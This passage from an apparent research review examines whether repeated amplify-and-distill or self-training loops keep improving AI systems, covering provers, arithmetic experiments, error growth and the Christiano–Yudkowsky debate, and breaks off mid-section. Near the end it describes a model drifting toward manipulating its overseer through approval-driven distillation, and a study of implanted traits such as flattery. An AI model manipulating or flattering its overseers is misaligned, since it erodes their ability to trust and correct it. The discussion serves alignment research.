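ProofOptimizer's gains shrank from 15.8 to 3.9 points on miniF2F but stayed between 1.3 and 1.7 points on PutnamBench, although the same models were tested on both. The miniF2F gains shrank even though the proofs could still be shortened. When Gu and colleagues applied the final model repeatedly to its own shortened proofs, with many attempts each time, the average reduction in length reached 87.9 percent.

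OProver's gains did not shrink steadily. The 8B model gained 6.7, 0.8 and 4.8 points in successive rounds, so its progress would have looked like a plateau after the second. The 32B model gained more in its second round than in its first, even though it had less room left to improve. One possible reason is that each round improved the search as well as the model, by adding proofs to the collection the model could draw on. Two or three rounds are too few to show whether that effect would last.

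An exact checker also did not prevent a loss of variety. Gu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning after two rounds of expert iteration. On PutnamBench, the resulting model shortened proofs by an average of 14.9 percent in one attempt, compared with 8.2 percent for a model given a third round of expert iteration. With 32 attempts, the reinforcement learning model shortened them by only 21.1 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the other model.

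### What progress between frontier models can show

Models have become much better at formal mathematics while developers trained more of them against checkable rewards. Polu and colleagues' best model proved 36.6 percent of the miniF2F test problems in 2022, and OProver-32B reached 93.3 percent in 2026. The gain between these two models does not by itself show that additional rounds of training keep improving a model.

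OProver reports that its 32B model scored 84.7 percent before its first round, so 48 of the 57 points that finally separated it from the 2022 model came before any of its own rounds. It had about 40 times as many parameters as the 2022 model, different training data, and a different proof search method. Some of that data may have come from earlier training loops, so even the 48 points do not measure progress without such loops.

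*MerLean-Prover* (2026) runs Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, inside a program that repeatedly attempts proofs and checks them in Lean. Without further training as a prover, it solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The specialised systems Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 10 and 11. A stronger general model and a better procedure can thus outweigh specialised training. But the comparison does not show that repeated training is useless, because Claude's own development may have included much learning from checkable answers.

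Benchmark gains between successive frontier models don't isolate the value of another round, because changes in the base model, data, computation and method all contribute. To measure that value, a developer would have to start with two copies of the same model, give one the extra round, and use the same amount of computation on the other in a different way. Polu and colleagues came close to this in 2022 with a small model.

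### Keeping a prover supplied with new problems

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) explains why training on a fixed collection of problems eventually stops helping. Suppose a prover practises on 100 ordinary theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Once it can prove the 100 theorems, only the conjecture remains, and it is so much harder that small improvements in the prover make no measurable difference.

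One remedy is to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements automatically. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used this method to start a loop of expert iteration, which needs statements but not their proofs. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, did the same on a much larger scale, training on 80 million problems according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For an especially hard problem, it also generated variants and trained on those, which created easier steps towards solving the original.

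The prover's own mistakes can also provide new training material. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a system that repairs failed proofs. As the system improves, it makes different kinds of mistakes, so each round supplies repairs that the previous model had no chance to learn.

Another approach trains the model to invent conjectures. The system in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) looks for ones that are hard but within its current ability. In arithmetic, the share of its conjectures it could prove held steady for three rounds and then fell, though the failed attempts still seemed to produce useful training data.

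In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that the number of theorems a self-play system proves can grow exponentially if theorems are well connected to one another and the prover learns well enough from its training data. They also discuss a common failure in practice, where the model generates artificially complicated theorems of little importance. An exact checker cannot prevent this, because a pointless theorem can have a valid proof. The number of proved theorems can therefore grow exponentially without steady gains on problems people care about.

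These loops can run longer than those in the answer-key experiments, and much of the reason seems to be their supply of useful new problems. The answer-key experiments reused the same few thousand questions and often trained mostly on easy ones. The comparison is not controlled, since the game programs also started from random play, used far more computation and had a powerful search. Even under these favourable conditions, gains on a fixed test usually shrank. AlphaGo Zero was still improving after hundreds of rounds, but at a small fraction of its early pace.

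## Experiments in which the problems get harder each round

Useful new problems are hard to find in formal mathematics, but a short program can generate as many arithmetic problems as anyone wants and make them slightly harder by, for example, moving from 16-digit to 17-digit addition. Experiments on tasks like this raise the difficulty as the model improves and measure progress by the largest problem it can solve. In some of them, progress has continued for dozens of rounds without slowing. The first direct test of IDA, in 2018, also used tasks of this kind.

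### The 2018 test of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues gave the model X a set of facts and asked it questions about them. A hand-written program took the role of the person, H. It split each question into subquestions for X and could also look up single facts without error. The last column shows how many times training called this program.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
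|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of the same rearrangement? | Apply half as many, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x, if x := f(y, z)? | Evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first \* with 0 and then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
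| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The problems began at size 8 (for example, a rearrangement of eight items) and grew to size 64. The size increased whenever X's answers matched the amplified system's at least 85 percent of the time. This rule needs no answer key because it compares X only with the amplified system it is learning from.

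Permutation powering shows most clearly how the levels build on one another. Suppose the rearrangement σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 3. Applying σ twice to 1 gives 2, so σ²(1) = 2. H can find this alone with two look-ups, and X learns to give such answers directly. To find σ⁴(1), H asks X for σ²(1), which is 2, and then for σ²(2), which is 3. X learns these answers as well, and H can then use them to find σ⁸. In general,

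σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)),

and an odd power takes one more look-up. Five levels of doubling cover every power up to 63.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on the true answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took between three and ten calls to X and to the second model, which imitates H. The main advantage was needing fewer examples, since learning from true answers took tens of millions, while the imitator of H needed at most 24,000 examples of how to split a question. Christiano and colleagues expect splitting to be easier to learn than answering on realistic tasks too, although they think realistic tasks would require far more examples than these five did.

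#### Accuracy at each depth

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy of X and of the amplified system separately at each depth, from depth 1 (the second and third powers) to depth 5 (powers 32 to 63). At depth 1, the amplified system quickly reaches 100 percent because H needs no help, and X follows a little behind. The amplified system then improves at depth 2, again followed by X, and the same pattern continues up to depth 5.

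X is always less accurate than the system it imitates. The amplified system at one depth is also slightly less accurate than X at the depth below, because it needs several correct answers from X. All the accuracy curves fall briefly whenever the problems get larger.

On any fixed set of questions, then, the amplified system's lead shrinks towards zero, as it did in the self-checking experiments of Song and colleagues. But here a new lead opens up at the next depth. The loop can keep learning as long as there is a next depth and X is accurate enough to help with it.

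The experiment does not show how long that would be. Training was continuous, with X learning from the amplified system's answers as they were produced, so there were no separate rounds to compare. The tasks also had a fixed maximum difficulty, so a curve that flattened near the end would only have shown that X had learned the task. And because a program split the problems, the results don't show whether people can split real ones. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called their exploration of these methods preliminary.

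### How errors grow with depth

If an answer depends on several others, a small error rate can become a large one. Suppose that each level adds an error with probability ε, for instance because X imitates the team imperfectly, and that each answer needs two correct subanswers from the level below. The first level needs only look-ups. If A_d is the accuracy at depth d, then

A_1 = 1 − ε and A_d = (1 − ε) · A_(d−1)².

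Accuracy is therefore 1 − ε at the first level, (1 − ε)³ at the second, (1 − ε)⁷ at the third, (1 − ε)³¹ at the fifth and (1 − ε)¹⁰²³ at the tenth.

| Error added per level | Accuracy after 5 levels | Accuracy after 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 90% |

Each extra level roughly halves the error rate that the system can tolerate.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that two mistakes never cancel out. Real mistakes tend to cluster on difficult inputs, which makes accuracy fall more slowly. If the two subanswers were always right or wrong together, accuracy after five levels at ε = 1 percent would be 0.99⁵, or 95 percent.

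Training can also do better than the formula, because the network doesn't have to copy every mistake. If 97 percent of the training answers follow one simple rule and the rest are scattered errors, a network may learn the rule and ignore the errors. This works much less well if the errors follow a pattern of their own. Continuous training also helps because, as X improves at depth 3, the amplified system produces better answers at depth 4, and these replace the earlier ones.

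The way H splits a question also matters. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for a first step, compares it with a second suggestion, which may be a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer. This procedure can improve a poor answer to the same question, whereas permutation powering passes on any mistake from the level below.

#### Voting and long chains of steps

Repetition is the simplest protection against random errors. If a system makes a mistake 1 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three attempts is wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. This raises accuracy after five levels from 73 to 99 percent. But as with R-Zero's labels, a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the attempts share.

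*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A language model chose each move separately, and the system took a vote among at least three sampled answers at every step. Even a 50 percent chance of an error-free run required fewer than one mistake per 1.5 million moves after voting. The system did not train on its results, so this was amplification without distillation, on a puzzle that splits perfectly into small steps.

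Long chains also change what counts as a diminishing return. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that a model completes half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show how the length of the task can grow exponentially while step accuracy improves ever more slowly:

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
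|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1 |
| 71% | 21 points | 2 |
| 84% | 13 points | 4 |
| 92% | 8 points | 8 |
| 96% | 4 points | 16 |

A training loop with these results would seem to be slowing down if tested on single steps, but progressing steadily if tested on long tasks. The formula again assumes independent errors at a constant rate, but the same paper finds that real language models' accuracy is not constant over long tasks and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

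### Learning longer additions

The earliest long run of this kind with a language model resembles IDA quite closely. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) taught a 582-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to six digits. The model learned both to answer immediately and to take one written step, which finds the last digit of the sum and leaves a shorter addition. This step let the model turn an unfamiliar seven-digit addition into a familiar six-digit one. The model then trained to answer seven-digit additions immediately, and used that ability to work on eight digits.

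Zhang and Parkes gave the model no correct answers after the first phase, so they relied on consistency checks. The model shortened each problem by one to five digits, guessed the full answer each time, and took a majority vote. It also solved both a + b and b + a, and the loop discarded the problem if the answers differed.

The loop succeeded for 22 rounds, from 7 to 28 digits, and failed at 29. The final model answered at least 98 percent of 29-digit additions correctly, but 52 percent of 32-digit additions and 2 percent of 34-digit additions. Zhang and Parkes attribute the failure to accumulated errors and suggest that a larger model or a stricter check might have allowed more rounds. A smaller model, whose first phase covered additions of up to eight digits, reached 24 digits.

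#### From 16 digits to 100

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues got further with a simpler method. They first trained a model with only 14 million parameters on 2 million correct additions of up to 16 digits. Both the numbers and the answers were written last digit first, so that the model could carry as it wrote. In the first round, the model answered 50,000 17-digit additions and trained on its own answers, along with all the earlier data. Each later round added one digit. After about 84 rounds, the model could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

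Copying a string of digits worked equally well. A model first trained on strings of up to 10 characters could copy strings of more than 120 after about 100 rounds.

This loop has no amplification step. The model trains on its own unfiltered answers, so the generation-verification gap is exactly zero in every round. It still improves because a model that has practised on 16-digit problems usually gets 17-digit problems right without help, and practising on those makes it better at 18-digit problems.

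A further test suggests that the models learned something close to the general rule. Randomly chosen numbers rarely require a long series of carries, as 99,999 + 1 does. After ten rounds that ended at 19 digits, Lee and colleagues tested a model on additions that carried through 20 digits in a row, which it had never practised. It remained almost perfect with the digits in reverse order, while a second model's accuracy fell to 80 percent with the digits in their normal order.

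#### Why the schedule can speed up

The model could handle problems with more digits than any it had practised, and the number of extra digits it could handle with at least 99 percent accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

Suppose a model can always handle numbers 10 percent longer than those it has trained on. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds if each round adds one digit, but only 20 if each round increases the length by the full 10 percent. Lee and colleagues tried a schedule of the second kind, and it did need far fewer rounds. In multiplication, getting from 5-digit to 10-digit numbers took 19 rounds instead of 41.

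The researchers chose each new length by measuring the model's accuracy against the correct answers. A developer without an answer key would have to estimate that accuracy, and an overestimate would fill the next round's training data with wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues repeated the reverse-addition experiment with pretrained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Both extended their range faster than the small model trained from scratch, and the larger Llama model extrapolated further in each round than the smaller one. This is encouraging for using such loops with larger models, though the evidence comes from one task and two model sizes.

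### When errors accumulate

On harder tasks, the unfiltered loop failed. The table shows what happened with and without a filter.

| Task | Largest size with correct answers supplied | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, normal digit order | 10 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds | Above 98% up to 70 digits after 60 rounds |
| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% correct on 6 × 6 digits after 7 rounds | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds |
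| Mazes with longer paths | 9 steps | Collapsed | About 30 steps |
| Mazes with more junctions | 30 junctions | Gradually declined | Training answers stayed above 99.7% correct |

Zhang and Parkes call the cause "error avalanching". A model that makes a few mistakes on 11-digit problems trains on those mistakes, which makes it worse at 12 digits, so the next set of training answers contains more mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the answers the model had just trained on. The accuracy of the training answers therefore needs to stay very close to 100 percent.

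#### Two filters that need no answer key

The first filter uses answer length. A model attempting a problem that is too long for it often leaves out digits or whole steps of the working. Correct answers to problems of the same size have similar lengths, so Lee and colleagues compared each answer with the longest in its batch and removed those that were much shorter. For multiplication, the limit was ten tokens. This filter alone was enough for addition in the normal digit order.

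The second filter is a vote between separately trained models. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On problems with 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, the models were right 31 percent of the time on average, while 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The vote helped because different models seldom made the same mistake in a long calculation. For mazes, Lee and colleagues used three models and required all of them to agree.

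The benefit came from the models' independence, not from the additional data. A single model did worse when it trained on five times the usual number of its own unfiltered answers. On larger problems, five models trained on the same generated answers also did worse than models that each generated their own.

In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked every move, even though voting had no access to the correct answers. This may not carry over to yes-or-no questions, because models that get one wrong all give the same answer, while a maze path is long and can go wrong in many ways.

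#### Which errors do the most damage

Lee and colleagues also tested how many errors the loop could tolerate. They deliberately corrupted some of the training answers in round 5 or round 20 of reverse addition, then continued for another five rounds. The loop tolerated errors up to a threshold and collapsed beyond it. The threshold was higher in round 20, apparently because the model had learned the rule better after more training.

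Random errors did surprisingly little harm. In a separate test, a model still performed well after a round in which up to 80 percent of the new answers were random numbers of the correct length. Missing digits and digits off by one, the mistakes the models make in practice, did more harm. A model's own mistakes also did more harm than random ones at the same error rate.

As training continued, the models learned to solve longer problems but did not correct their old mistakes. On 19-digit problems that a model had once answered incorrectly, its accuracy fell further because it had memorised the wrong answers as exceptions to the rule.

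### A proof that the length can double each round

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, each round of self-training can double the length of the problems a model solves. One of the tasks is like following a ball under one of five cups while someone shuffles the cups. The model reads a list of shuffles and writes down the ball's position after each one.

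A model trained on short lists can handle lists that are only moderately longer, because it learns to find the relevant shuffle somewhat imprecisely. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cups, and 24 of them move a ball from the second cup to the fourth. If the model uses the wrong shuffle, it may still get the right answer, so training does little to make it more precise. In a long list, the irrelevant shuffles then interfere too much. Tasks where only one action leads from each state to the next do not have this problem, and training on short lists is enough for much longer ones.

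Training in stages solves the cup-shuffling problem. A model that has learned to follow 2^k shuffles can also follow 2^(k+1) with a very small error. It labels lists of that length itself, trains on them, and can then double the length again. About ten rounds are enough to reach 1,000 shuffles, and the doubling can continue up to the longest list that the setting allows. In experiments with shuffles of five objects, the model improved from stage to stage as expected.

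In the proof, the model avoids an error avalanche partly because of how it is trained. One component applies a single shuffle, and another finds the right shuffle in the list. The first component learns from correct answers and then stays fixed, so the model's own labels cannot damage it. Later rounds train only the second. The theorem covers a one-layer network on an artificial task, so it shows that growth of this kind is possible but not that large language models will achieve it.

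### Self-play pretraining

In addition and shuffling, the next harder problem is obvious. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had a model search for the next problems itself. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs. A machine runs them to get the correct outputs, which a second network, the learner, practises predicting one byte at a time. Both networks start from random parameters and never train on human data.

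The generator's reward has to favour programs that the learner can learn from. Rewarding difficulty alone would fail, because random bytes are maximally hard to predict but contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead calculate how training on a program's output would change the learner's parameters, and compare this with how the parameters have changed since halfway through the run. The reward is high when both changes are large and in the same direction. It is low for programs the learner has mastered, which would hardly change the parameters, and for random output, which would change them in unrelated directions.

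#### What further rounds added

The learner gradually became better at predicting text, images, music and speech that it had never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues describe the prediction error as

L = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the total computation, E is a floor that further computation cannot lower, and A and α are constants. For text, α was 0.123. Each doubling of computation therefore removed about 8 percent of the distance to the floor, and halving that distance would take about 280 times as much. These are clearly diminishing returns, but of a predictable kind, and the exponents were similar to those for models that train directly on natural data.

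The curve combines the effects of larger models, more rounds and averaging over several models, so it does not show the effect of rounds alone. In a separate experiment that comes closer, Cowsik and colleagues collected equally large sets of programs from the generator at different points in its training and trained a new, small learner on each set. The learners did better on text, audio and images when the programs included those from later rounds, so later rounds were producing better training data and the improvement did not come just from training for longer.

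By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci numbers and quadratic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found no such program among 164 million random ones, more than the loop would generate in 53,000 rounds. Learners trained on random programs also improved much more slowly.

This steady progress contrasts with question-writing loops such as R-Zero that declined after a few rounds. The loop may have avoided that decline because its outputs were correct, it rewarded what the learner could learn, and it kept replaying old programs. However, all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and only basic abilities. A learner with 1 million parameters needed 5.3 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 7.8 after training on random programs and 8 for blind guessing. When Cowsik and colleagues went on to train a larger learner on natural data, it learned faster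 than a new model, but its advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of training.

### What the successful tasks have in common

The same rule works at every size in copying, addition, mazes and permutation powering. A model that can add one column of digits and carry the result needs no new method to add the hundredth. But the training data has to show the rule. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on multiplication without written intermediate steps could not multiply slightly larger numbers, so they produced no usable training data for the next round.

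Larger real problems often require different knowledge as well as more steps. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. This question splits into others about passenger numbers, construction costs, interest rates and the effects on different neighbourhoods, and skill at answering one helps little with the others. Other work, such as checking a long proof or making the same change throughout a large program, involves applying a few rules many times. An amplify-and-distill loop might extend those abilities much as it extends addition.

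The arithmetic experiments also had an exact measure of difficulty. This mattered because large jumps, such as going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 digits, gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. They see defining difficulty in ordinary mathematics and language as an open problem. One possible substitute is the model's own success rate, which a proof checker or a set of software tests can measure reliably. Where no such check exists, developers could use agreement between several models, which is less reliable. Self-play pretraining had no preset order of difficulty. The order emerged from training on the reward, an approach that has so far worked only with very small models.

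Finally, new problems were easy to generate in every round. Random numbers make valid addition problems, so Lee and colleagues' models never had to write their own. Random mathematical statements are mostly false or pointless, and models that write their own questions tend to repeat themselves. Computer programs are an intermediate case, because a machine can run any number of random programs and report the correct output, but a model learns very little from most of them. For questions like which of two transport systems to choose, no comparable method can supply thousands of slightly harder cases with trustworthy answers.

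## Whether the results carry over to iterated amplification

IDA is aimed at exactly such questions, and no published experiment has yet run it on them for many rounds. Results from other loops are informative about IDA only where those loops rise or stall for reasons that IDA shares. The argument for repeating amplification and distillation many times rests on four premises:

1. In every round, a person working with copies of the model gives better answers than the model alone.
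2. Distillation passes most of this lead on to the next model.
3. The gains from all the rounds add up to something large.
4. Errors and changes in the model's values do not build up along the way.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong criticised the scheme but had no real objection to the second premise, which he regarded as an empirical matter. His *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) includes a version of the third premise as a key assumption, namely that some experts can keep applying amplification until they reach "arbitrarily high capabilities".

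### Gains that never add up to much

The first two premises can hold in every round while the third fails. If the first round adds 8 points to a score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, every round helps, yet a thousand rounds add less than 16 points in total. Logarithmic growth, like that of Polu and colleagues' prover, has no such limit. If round t adds 8/t points, the first four rounds add 8, 4, 2.7 and 2, and the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

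| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if round t adds 8/t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 41.5 |

Many of the language-model experiments stopped after three rounds, where the two columns differ by less than a point.

Christiano calls a hard limit on total improvement an obstruction. An obstruction exists if all the models that a network of a given size could become can be divided into a weaker and a stronger group, such that amplifying a model from the weaker group never makes it as good as any model in the stronger group. Training that starts in the weaker group then stays there, however many rounds it runs.

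Suppose a person can judge a piece of music only by hearing all of it, and cannot work out the quality of the whole from the quality of its parts. If the person works in one-hour sessions, no number of rounds produces a model that can judge a two-hour piece. Christiano's own example is a person whose brain contains an arbitrary function that others can consult only by feeding in one bit per second. He considers this obstruction harmless if the function is just noise, but serious if it contains knowledge about how to make accurate predictions.

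If the person and the method of splitting questions stay the same, and every distillation is perfect, then under mild assumptions the loop approaches a fixed point. The answers at that point are the ones an unlimited tree of copies of the person would give if each copy worked for one session. So the third premise is mostly a claim about people. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* leaves open whether a big enough team of people could work through reasoning of any complexity, or whether some sound reasoning is beyond human understanding.

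#### What repetition saves

If the end goal is a tree of people, a developer could in principle build the tree once and distill it once. Some people in the online debate about IDA have proposed this because distilling only once would introduce errors only once.

The objection concerns how much computation each method needs. If each question is split into three subquestions, a tree with ten levels needs 29,524 answers for every training example. IDA uses distilled helpers, so it needs four answers per example in each round, or 40 over ten rounds, which is about 740 times fewer. With three levels, however, the tree needs 13 answers and three rounds of IDA need up to 12. A three-round experiment therefore cannot show much advantage for IDA over splitting questions more deeply, even if IDA works as its supporters hope.

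### Reasons to expect IDA to keep going

Filtering can only select among answers that the model already gives, so a fixed filter has nothing left to remove after one perfect round. Splitting a question into parts can produce an answer that no copy of the model would have given. In Christiano's example, a model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre. A person who asks for both amounts gets about 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is five or six times as soluble. If the model answers the original question only with "I don't know", its pass@k on that question is zero for every k.

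The difference can be large even when the model sometimes solves the whole problem in one attempt. Suppose a problem has six independent parts, a helper solves each part 90 percent of the time, and one attempt in 10,000 at the whole problem succeeds. A team that splits the problem would solve it 53 percent of the time. Sampling would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and a reliable verifier to identify it.

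This contrast was clearer in 2018 than it is now. Current language models that write out their reasoning already split the problem within a single attempt, and the filtered self-training loops trained on such reasoning. Some participants in the debate have therefore suggested treating these loops as a test of IDA, with the model serving as both the person and the helpers. On that view, the loops' plateaus are some evidence against the third premise. Splitting is also not always better than a direct attempt. In J-Zero, a judge usually preferred the direct answer until the fourth round, so the first premise failed at the start of the loop.

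IDA's supporters can also argue that the person adds information that a closed loop lacks. If the person corrects a mistaken split or adds a fact in each round, the theorem that repetition cannot improve on the original data does not apply. But the person will probably do a smaller share of the work over time. In the 2018 experiments, the model that imitated the splitting program replaced it in nearly all calls. After that, the loop receives new human information only if the questions change enough that the imitation needs correcting. Christiano does not consider the human essential to the method, and thinks developers may start from a simple core of good reasoning instead.

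The new questions may be a better reason for optimism. In permutation powering, the amplified system's lead vanished on questions that X had mastered and reappeared on harder ones. This kind of progress can continue while scores on a fixed test stay flat, so a plateau on GSM8K is weak evidence that a loop now training on harder questions has stopped improving.

### Reasons to expect IDA to stall too

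#### The network may not absorb what the team finds

AlphaGo Zero's search still played far better than its network alone after more than a thousand rounds. If a Go network cannot learn everything that its search finds, a language model may also fail to learn everything that a large team can do. A developer can use a larger network in later rounds, but some of the later gains would then come from size, and the loop would keep needing larger networks.

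Answering the subquestions that make up a task may also be harder to learn than the task itself. A network trained on millions of translated sentences can learn to translate without being able to explain any grammar. A person who splits a translation into subquestions might need helpers that can list the possible meanings of a phrase, recognise an idiom and judge which reading is plausible. If the network cannot learn to answer those questions, iterated amplification stops improving at translation, even though ordinary training would succeed. Christiano accepts this as a general restriction on the method.

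#### The person may not know how to split the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this objection most forcefully in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines copies of a clever person who know only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra in a day, and then stop existing. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, when no copy lasts long enough to understand the idea. Yudkowsky doubts that notes passed between copies can replace that understanding, unless the copies are blindly executing a program that does the thinking for them.

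Thirteen doublings turn one day of thinking into 8,192 days, but IDA supplies these as separate days, and each copy of the person knows only what the other copies have managed to write down for it. One person thinking for the same total time, more than 22 years, would have plenty of time to learn calculus. The sessions are short because, according to Yudkowsky's account of Christiano's view, a developer could not collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

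Yudkowsky also describes a Go program that would reach a plateau. Its network finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. A second network learns to go directly to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, and then runs for another 200. If the first network stops improving after a certain number of steps, the second only reaches the same plateau sooner. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because it learns from the results of finished games, whereas IDA has no outside signal of that kind.

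In a reply published with the criticism, Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting the person think for arbitrarily long. He does not consider this a strong objection, because he expects even people with little time to converge eventually on good enough answers. He has raised a similar difficulty himself, asking how people who have never encountered calculus could write a good textbook on general relativity in one-day sessions, which he calls a hard problem. He and Yudkowsky seem to disagree mainly about how much thinking can be divided into small pieces. Christiano suggests settling this with experiments on concrete tasks.

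#### The helpers may share the same mistakes

All the helpers in a round are copies of one model, so they tend to fail on the same questions. The human overseer may share their mistakes. If linguists generally held a wrong theory of some grammatical construction, every overseer trained in linguistics would break questions about it into the wrong subquestions, and asking more copies would not help.

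Ordinary training can correct such a mistake from customer complaints, because gradient descent adjusts every part of the network that contributed to the bad translation. In a tree of thousands of subquestions, it is much less clear what to change. Participants in the debate proposed starting from the corrected translation and working down the tree, checking at each point which subanswer would have to change. That might work where the steps are easy to trace, but the search could be a very large task.

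#### Sharpened models may make worse teams

Suppose three helpers are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. Now suppose a round of training raises each helper to 93 percent but makes all three always give the same answer. The vote is then right only 93 percent of the time, so it has become less accurate even though each helper has improved.

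The loss of variety among helpers matters less for narrow factual subquestions, where IDA mainly needs accuracy. It matters more when the person wants several different plans or uses disagreement between helpers to detect mistakes. A developer could keep some helpers from earlier rounds, which should restore some of the variety with little extra effort.

Of these four limits, the capacity limit has the best evidence, since it appeared in a system with a strong search and an exact record of wins. The limit on how well people can split tasks may be the most serious, but there is hardly any evidence about it, because programs and models have done nearly all the splitting in experiments.

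### Keeping errors from multiplying

Small error rates can grow quickly when each answer depends on several others. Christiano proposes to address this with reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a model that usually behaves well into a group that fails less often.

In his simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among the most popular. If each copy has an error rate of ε, two copies are bad only about 3ε² of the time, and the group then fails. Having just one bad copy is much more common, at about 3ε. In that case, choosing at random would pick the bad copy's proposal a third of the time and leave the error rate at ε, so the procedure helps only if the two good copies can recognise a bad proposal better than chance.

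The table shows how this might work over several rounds. It assumes that the error rate starts at 0.1 percent and that each round's answer relies on ten answers from the round before, any one of which can make it wrong. Two correct copies outvote a wrong one 90 percent of the time. A second vote chooses among the winners of three first votes, so it requires nine attempts.

| Votes per round | Error after round 1 | Error after round 2 | Error after round 3 |
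|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Two votes are just enough here to hold the error rate steady. But judging one another's proposals leaves the copies less time for the question. Suppose amplification adds 10 points of ability in a round and each vote reduces that gain by 3, so the round gains 4 points after two votes. If amplification later adds only 6 points, the two votes cancel the gain and progress stops, even though the team without voting would still be clearly better than the model alone.

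Christiano's more general version of the condition is that amplification must gain more ability for each tenfold rise in the error rate than voting loses for each tenfold reduction. He considered this plausible but far from certain. The condition connects the third premise to the fourth, because a loop that loses part of every gain to error correction will plateau earlier.

Voting on advice is harder than voting on sums. A sum has one correct answer, so all the sound copies will agree on it, while a request for advice may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies cannot recognise one another's good answers, voting does not reduce the 1 percent risk of choosing the bad one. A plan with many steps adds another difficulty, because a copy that takes over halfway has to understand what the previous copy intended.

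The scheme also assumes that failures are rare and independent. If each copy gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65 percent of the time. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause bad behaviour, such as a misleading argument that persuades every copy, as a separate problem called security amplification.

### Traits passed from model to model

Values could drift in at least two ways, randomly or steadily in one direction. If each round changes a trait by one unit, after 100 rounds the trait is typically 10 units from where it started if the directions are random, and 100 units away if they are all the same. Armstrong worries about both kinds of drift. He describes the loop as a random walk guided by imperfect local criteria, but he also gives an example of a steady push, in which a person runs several copies of the model and stops as soon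 as one produces a plan he likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins approval fastest, and a few more rounds could produce a model that is very good at manipulating him.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow when each model trains on its predecessor's output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating something changes nothing further.) They first gave a model one of seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone (which they call "bliss"), superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for human nature, a tendency to give risky financial advice, or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. GPT-4o-mini then scored, from 1 to 100, how strongly each later model showed the trait on 12 questions. They counted a trait as growing if its score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with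 the trait.

#### Imitation mostly preserves or weakens a trait

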